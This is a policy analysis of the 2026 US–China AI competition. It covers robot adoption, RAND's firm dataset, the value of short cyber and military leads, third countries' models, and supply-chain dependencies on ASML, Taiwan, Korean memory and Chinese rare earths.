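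China's scale is easiest to see in its factories. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, about five times America's 393,700, according to CSIS. It also accounted for 54 percent of the robots installed worldwide that year, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. But most of the gap with the United States disappears after adjusting for population. China had about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people and the United States about 1.8, based on the populations implied by Microsoft's survey.

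Robots are also a poor measure of AI adoption, because most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't need anything close to a frontier model. But they do give China's factories, suppliers and engineers experience with automation, which should help if smarter robots become useful.

China's lead in humanoid robots is much larger, but the industry is tiny. Chinese firms made about 90 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). Unitree sold 5,500 of its G1 and AgiBot sold 5,168 of its A2, which together equal about half a percent of China's industrial robots. Chan writes that carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines. The Chinese industry also depends on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, so the shortage of American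 chips could slow China even in its strongest field.

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, is often cited as evidence that China is ahead in putting AI into the physical world. RAND built a dataset of 1,181 companies that develop AI, 743 American and 438 Chinese, and left out companies that only deploy it. Zhou (2026) reprints part of the study under the title *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, but RAND did not survey firms about their use of AI.

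RAND's team started with 26,629 candidates from job histories, research papers, patents and lists of AI companies, according to the Chinese edition by 刘 (2026), in *美智库*. It then used AI search agents to fill in each firm's details, compared their answers with those of human reviewers for 25 firms, and kept only the variables on which the two agreed more than 90 percent of the time. The results show a clear difference in emphasis, and Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) gives the figures for humanoid robots. But multiplying each percentage by the number of firms makes several of the differences look much smaller.

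| Field | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% (about 110 firms) | 30% (about 130) |
| Transport | 15% (about 110) | 26% (about 115) |
| Energy | 6% (about 45) | 12% (about 55) |
| Humanoid robots | 2% (about 15) | 12% (about 55) |
| Health care and life sciences | 28% (about 210) | 17% (about 75) |
| Scientific research | 10% (about 75) | 5% (about 20) |

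The share of AI developers in manufacturing is twice as high in China as in the United States, but China has only about 20 more such firms, because RAND found far more American developers overall. Humanoid robots are the exception. The Chinese counts are minimums, since Chinese firms disclose less, and a giant carmaker and a small start-up each count as one firm. The dataset therefore supports the claim that China's AI industry leans towards physical products, but it can't show that Chinese factories use AI more.

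RAND also warns against inferring wide use from OpenRouter, where Chinese models had caught up with American ones by April 2026. According to 刘, a separate RAND analysis of web traffic put the Chinese share of the world market at only about 13 percent, up from 3 percent.

Ding's doubts about China still seem reasonable. CSIS describes China's cloud adoption as relatively low and concludes that it is unclear whether China has a diffusion advantage. China is well ahead in making robots, while the United States seems to be ahead in the share of people who use AI. Nobody has measured which country gets more economic value from AI.

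### Cyber capability

Ding (2023) limits his theory to economic competition, and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. Hacking is the clearest case where the best model can be worth more than wide use.

The owner of a model that can find undiscovered software flaws can report them so that developers fix them, or keep them secret and use them to break into other people's systems. As long as no rival has an equally good model, the owner can search important software first and learn of dangers that others don't know about. JPMorganChase expects China to develop a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, at which point the balance will shift again. Some people in China have called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that this time China was surprised.

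The advantage lasted about seven months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Mythos at attacking simulated networks. Chinese state hackers may have had a better model sooner. The security director Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that outsiders can't see China's unpublished models.

How much defenders can do in that time depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix every two months. After t months, the share still exposed is

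2^(−t/2)

If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are fixed every two months, a three-month lead leaves 35 percent open to attack when the rival catches up, a six-month lead leaves 12.5 percent, and a nine-month lead about 4 percent. The two-month figure is invented, and hospitals and power companies may take far longer to install fixes. But the calculation shows why a few extra months can matter for defence. Wide adoption matters even here, because a fix protects only the people who install it.

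A short lead in hacking can have lasting effects, which is rarely true of a short lead in writing emails. Someone who breaks into a network in May and leaves a hidden way back in may still have access in December, even if a rival's model has helped to close the original flaw.

### Can armed forces use a lead of months?

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning a prototype into something commanders trust. A battlefield system needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may use it, and connections to older equipment. It also has to work when an enemy cuts its communications. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides models only through the cloud, so the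 armed forces can't build them into weapons or field equipment.

*Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, compares AI with electricity, which changed warfare broadly but slowly. That supports the expectation of a long delay. It doesn't follow that the lead expires, however. If both countries take three years to field a new system, the one that starts six months earlier also finishes six months earlier. What matters is the difference between their delays:

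lead in the field = lead in models − (own fielding time − rival's fielding time)

If the United States is six months ahead in models but takes three years to field a system that China can field in two, China will field it six months earlier. Estes similarly says that a three-month gap can vanish if the other side is better at using what it has.

Some people reply that armed forces can field software much faster than ships or aircraft. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. Perez says the US military already uses AI for intelligence and planning, largely through platforms from companies such as Palantir, and that Ukraine has adapted its autonomous drones during battle. Once a planning system is running, replacing the model inside it should take far less time than building the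 system did, so a lead of months is useful only to a force that has already built such a system.

Neither country has clearly put AI into wide military use. The Cipher Brief reports that Hegseth's strategy came without a matching budget, and that the Army's project for AI that works without reliable communications is at an early stage. China can direct civilian companies to help its armed forces, but the publication's example for DeepSeek is military health care rather than combat.

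The US government has also made part of the country's lead harder to use. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. After it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported. If the military can't buy Anthropic's models, it doesn't benefit from how good they are.

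### Where a lead of three to nine months pays

Such a lead is worth little to a country for ordinary office work. The executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week would gain more from using last spring's model for another hour than from switching to this winter's model. The lead is also worth little in robotics, where a better language model can't make up for missing factories and suppliers, and in weapons that take years to build. A country that wants the economic benefits of AI should worry more about worker training, data and old software than about whether its models are three or nine months ahead.

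The lead is worth much more in work that the follower's model can't yet do. In difficult programming, it earns a lot of revenue while it lasts. It is worth most in cyber defence, provided the leader uses the time to fix vulnerabilities, and a nine-month lead is worth far more there than a three-month one. Intelligence analysis and military planning fall in between, because the software is partly in place but a human still has to check and act on its output.

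The lead may also have some diplomatic value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that China was willing to hold constructive talks about AI safety "because we are in the lead". But Bessent is an American official describing Chinese motives, and China has its own reasons to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

In an essay that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations asks what a country could do to put itself in a categorically different position if it reached artificial general intelligence six months before its rival. If AI keeps improving at a pace that followers can match, the lead would probably make little difference outside cyber operations. If the first such system could do several years of research in those six months, the country that had it might gain a decisive advantage without first spreading it through the economy.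 The evidence from 2026 favours the first possibility, but it comes from models that still need people to direct most of their research.

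## What other countries have, and how far the American lead depends on them

No third country has a model that competes with the best American and Chinese ones, but several make things that American AI companies cannot do without. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and records which countries supply them. It counts what a country's companies supply separately from the work done in that country. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one involves work in Switzerland. Four elements involve work in Vietnam, while one is linked to a Vietnamese company.

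Neither kind of link gives a government control. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, and British researchers help build Gemini, but the company that owns the model is in California. Much of Britain's strength in AI therefore adds to the American lead.

### The best models outside the two leaders

The French company Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Before Amazon published Ergo, Mistral claimed that its model was well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) put it close to the big Chinese models but not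 to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and called its running cost its biggest flaw.

Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the Intelligence Index in late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. That score can't be compared with the 53 that GPT-6 Astra got in October, because the tests have since become much harder. Mistral Small 4 scored 11 on the version Astra took and only 4 on the new one. Large 4 is at best level with the leading Chinese models, which trail the American ones by three to five months, and its own lag is probably longer.

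South Korea has a good claim to third place too. In August, Artificial Analysis called the country a "solid third place globally" and partly credited public investment and a government project to develop independent Korean foundation models (Money Today, 2026). Around June, an unfinished model from the Korean start-up Upstage scored in the 40s on the Intelligence Index, according to AIScroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. The best Mistral model of the time scored 39.2 and Command A+, from Canada's Cohere, scored 37.2, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 51 at the start of version 4 of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. If the tests stayed comparable, the Upstage, Mistral and Cohere models were all more than six months behind the best American models.

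Other countries' models mostly serve local or specialised markets. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* lists Japan's PLaMo, which has versions for finance, health care and manufacturing, and the Emirati Falcon family, developed mainly around Arabic. Local languages give these companies limited protection from American competitors. American models took the top five places in Artificial Analysis' *Korean Language* ranking, which includes models from early 2026.

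Few countries publish separate figures for inference, so the table gives whatever is known about their current capacity. Most of the figures for planned capacity come from Europe 2031, which counts announced projects, and developers may not build them all.

| Country | Best-known domestic models and their lag | Capacity now | Planned data centres | Products in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4; probably more than 3–5 months (November 2026) | Mistral's own data centres, including a 4,000-chip training cluster | Up to 1 GW from Mistral by 2030 | Mistral, about $400 million annualized revenue (January 2026) |
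| Rest of the EU | Germany's Aleph Alpha; lag unknown | About 2 GW in all of Europe, including France and Britain (end of 2026) | About 21 GW in all of Europe by 2031 | Private systems for companies and governments |
| United Kingdom | Gemini, partly developed in London but American-owned | Marginal in AI supercomputers (April 2025) | At least one site above 500 MW by 2031 | Mostly American products |
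| Canada | Cohere Command A+; probably more than 6 months (June 2026) | Cohere's customers can run its models privately | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | Cohere's business systems |
| South Korea | Upstage's Solar preview; probably more than 6 months (June 2026) | No major publicly known AI site (June 2026) | 3 GW and 1 GW | Naver's HyperCLOVA X |
| Japan | PLaMo; lag unknown | Marginal in AI supercomputers (April 2025) | Several hundred megawatts | PLaMo and Rakuten's models |
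| India | Sarvam's models; lag unknown | Government programme with about 38,000 chips (2025) | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | Indian-language assistants |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon; lag unknown | American licences for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips (November 2025) | 5 GW | Arabic and regional services |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's ALLaM; lag unknown | American licences for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips (November 2025) | 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | Humain's Arabic chatbot |

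The supercomputer entries come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy found in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

### Lithography and Taiwan

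American companies design the best AI chips but import most of the hardware. Asia supplies 65 percent of the world's AI-related exports, and American imports of these goods have tripled since 2023, according to Allianz Trade figures in The Asset.

Every advanced chip depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031 and describes them as the main limit on AI compute. It forecasts that compute growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. ASML took roughly two decades to get the technology from research to volume production, so a new competitor would probably need at least ten years.

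If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories would keep running the machines they have until spare parts ran short. American companies would therefore lose growth in their chip supply before they lost existing supply. China would have less to lose because it can't buy the newest machines, though its factories also use older foreign machines. A deliberate Dutch cutoff is unlikely because ASML can't build its machines without American help, including the light sources it makes in San Diego.

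Taiwan is the more dangerous weak point. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes the supply chain's fragility to this dependence. Companies also package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining the processor to its memory, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). A new chip factory elsewhere therefore doesn't end the dependence if its chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

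TSMC is building factories in Arizona. It announced the first in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using its own engineers, supported by a working supply chain in Taiwan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes that factory as far from a viable substitute for Taiwan. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would probably take five to ten years, and longer if a war scattered the engineers.

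A war would not immediately erase the American lead in compute, because the chips already in data centres would still work. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a sevenfold American lead implies about 14 million. If the United States added nothing and China kept adding 1.1 million a year, the ratio after T years would be

14 / (2 + 1.1 × T)

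The American lead would fall from sevenfold to 4.5-fold after one year and 3.3-fold after two. But China's output depends partly on foreign memory, which a war would probably cut off too. If China produced 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly what IFP's figures imply it could make without foreign parts, the lead would still be 5.6-fold after two years. American laboratories would suffer sooner through their finances, because investors have paid for growth that new chips were supposed to make possible.

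Analysts disagree about which country a Taiwan crisis would hurt more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose Taiwanese chips but that China's own chip production would suffer less. Both can be right, because Epoch traces chips through the whole economy, including the many Chinese factories that put them into other products, while the other argument is about who could still make AI chips. The ability to make AI chips matters more for the American lead in AI.

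Export controls do more than any other policy to preserve the American lead, but they may also make a war over Taiwan, America's most important supplier, more likely. According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chip industry has protected the island because an attack would cut off China's own supply. Lawfare points out that this protection could weaken as the United States stops China from buying Taiwan's best chips. The effect may be small, because China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips and would suffer enormously in a war.

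AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* is more confident, because TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies and so falls within the American sphere of influence. That reliance is a good reason to expect TSMC to follow American export rules, but it doesn't protect TSMC against a blockade or an earthquake.

### Memory, materials and rare earths

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain, so there is little spare capacity. A new memory plant takes perhaps two to four years to build and bring to full production, and Micron would have to expand several times over to replace both Korean companies.

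An interruption in the supply of Korean memory would quickly cut Nvidia's output but might not end the United States' lead over China. Nvidia now produces nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese memory alone. If Micron could supply only a fifth of the memory Nvidia needs, Nvidia would still produce about 40 times as much. Chinese companies would also lose the Korean memory they smuggle in.

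Japan's position is harder to see. Liu and Turobov find that Japanese companies provide a few elements in each of many parts of the supply chain. They supply silicon wafers, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing chips, and other extremely pure materials. Switching a factory to another chemical can take from several months to two years, because engineers have to test it and adjust their process. If nobody else makes the material in volume, building a new plant would add more time.

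When Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean factories kept running by using their stocks and buying from other suppliers. But Japan never stopped those exports completely. If Japanese supplies of several materials stopped altogether, factories in Taiwan and South Korea would probably close within months, and the American lead would then erode as it would in a Taiwan crisis. Japan has little reason to cut off supplies, so an earthquake is a more likely cause than a political decision.

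China, by contrast, is a rival and has an obvious reason to use its supplies as leverage. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China provides more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. These metals aren't especially scarce in the ground, but refining them takes specialised plants. New mines and refineries outside China would probably take five years or more to replace most of its supply. Chipmakers need fairly small amounts, so they could get through a short interruption with stockpiles.

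China may be able to weaken the American lead without cutting off mineral supplies. JPMorganChase argues that China's hold on critical minerals has already made Washington reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes. If Beijing could trade rare earths for looser export controls, Chinese laboratories would get better chips without China having to make them. CFR's estimate of how much H200 sales would add to China's compute shows how much China could gain from such a bargain.

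Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises comparisons that focus on chips, clouds and models for overstating the American position and leaving out raw materials and components. Governments make a similar mistake. Liu and Turobov looked for 137 elements in 117 policy documents. About a third of all references concerned four of them, including public subsidies and national datasets, and a third of the elements didn't appear at all. A government that pays for its own language model may be overlooking a material or machine that would give it far more influence in Washington.

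### The Gulf and Southeast Asia as hosts

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to host computing on a large scale, mainly using American technology. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would use a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42 with Nvidia chips. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has ordered chips from Nvidia and AMD and agreed to build a data centre for xAI. Both countries have their own Arabic models, but American laboratories are the customers that justify sites of this size.

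Speed is the Gulf's main attraction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of data centres and found that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for electricity if it can open a year sooner. The United States and the Emirates top their ranking because major projects there move fastest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

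That makes the Gulf a useful backup if American grid connections become slower, but it has its own risks. An 18-month delay from war in the Middle East would drop the Emirates to fourth. In April, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail AI data centre construction worldwide but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may see such sites as a way to harm a rival.

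Europe 2031 lists Emirati and Saudi plans that add up to 8.5 gigawatts, about 2 percent of the 370 gigawatts it projects worldwide in 2031. The United States could lose all of this capacity and keep its lead, though a laboratory with its newest training cluster in Abu Dhabi would suffer much more than the country as a whole.

Southeast Asian data centres also run American chips, but some of their important customers, such as Alibaba, have been Chinese. Customers can "dial in remotely", as the researcher Lennart Heim put it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, so a chip's location reveals little about whose model it runs. The November rule on rented computing gives Washington more say over those customers. Malaysia and its neighbours could decide whom to host, but most of the chips they would need come from companies that must follow American rules.

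### Could a third country reach the frontier by 2030?

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to Epoch AI data charted in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. In a count of new language models from 2024 and 2025 in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), the leading country had 104, the second had 62, and the third had nine.

France is the strongest candidate to join them. Mistral has trained a very large model from scratch, owns its data centres and has paying customers. South Korea isn't far behind, and its memory companies could give the government something to trade for Nvidia chips. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI data centre operating in South Korea in June. The Emirates have money, power and access to chips, but no laboratory that has come close to the frontier.

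Mistral's main obstacle is compute. If each of its 4,000 training chips is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, its cluster is equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI calls the world's largest, is equivalent to nearly 1.2 million, about 126 times as many. To reach that level in 2030, Mistral would have to expand its cluster 3.4-fold a year for four years. If the largest site also grows 2.5-fold a year, Mistral would have to grow more than eightfold a year to catch it by then.

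Mistral may not need to match the leader's compute. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute than American companies have, partly by learning from American models, and Mistral can learn from the published models of both countries. It could also rent compute. Epoch AI pointed out in May that the leading American laboratories were using only part of the world's AI compute, but it expects that their share may grow much larger within a few years, which would leave less for a late starter to rent.

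Renting also takes money. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that Mistral had annualized revenue of about $400 million in January. Mistral had raised $2 billion in a round led by ASML, while Anthropic raised 40 times as much in its November share sale. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets a target of up to one gigawatt by 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think gigawatt projects in France will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

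Europe could try to do this together. In the more ambitious scenario in *Europe 2031*, Europe's share of world compute triples from 5 to 15 percent by 2031. Most of that gain comes from the American share, which ends about nine percentage points lower. Even if governments had committed to the new capacity in 2026, most of it would open only in 2030 or 2031. A French model could well be six to twelve months behind the frontier in 2030, which would be good enough for most work. To reach the frontier, France would probably need a breakthrough that greatly reduces the compute required, or an American slowdown.

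### American closed models or Chinese open ones?

A government that buys access to a closed American model depends on the company and the US government to keep supplying it. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights are the better instrument of state control, because no vendor can take back a model that a government already holds. The 2026 measurements contradict Grogan's belief that open models have reached the frontier, but a weaker model can still be useful to a government that fears losing access to the best one.

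Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral now pitches its models to businesses with this fear. Cohere's recent deal with Aleph Alpha serves a similar demand in Germany. Such companies let customers avoid choosing between the United States and China, but their models are weaker.

In practice, the choice is less clear-cut. Mistral also offers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own service. By contrast, Fugu Ultra, from Japan's Sakana, uses the American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts, according to Axios. If one American company cut Sakana off, Sakana could switch to another, but not if Washington restricted them all.

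Governments don't seem to have settled on either option. The Gulf states have tied their largest projects to American chips and laboratories. South Korea and France are paying for or promoting domestic models. According to JPMorganChase, part of China's strategy is to become the preferred infrastructure provider across much of the developing world. Most of this evidence describes what companies sell and governments announce, which may differ from what officials use every day.

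Open weights also give a government less independence than Grogan suggests. It can keep using an old Qwen or Kimi model forever, but Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and other companies may do the same. The government also needs chips to run a large model. Unless Chinese companies begin exporting good ones in volume, a government that chooses a Chinese model to escape American control will probably run it on Nvidia hardware, and may need Washington's permission to buy more.
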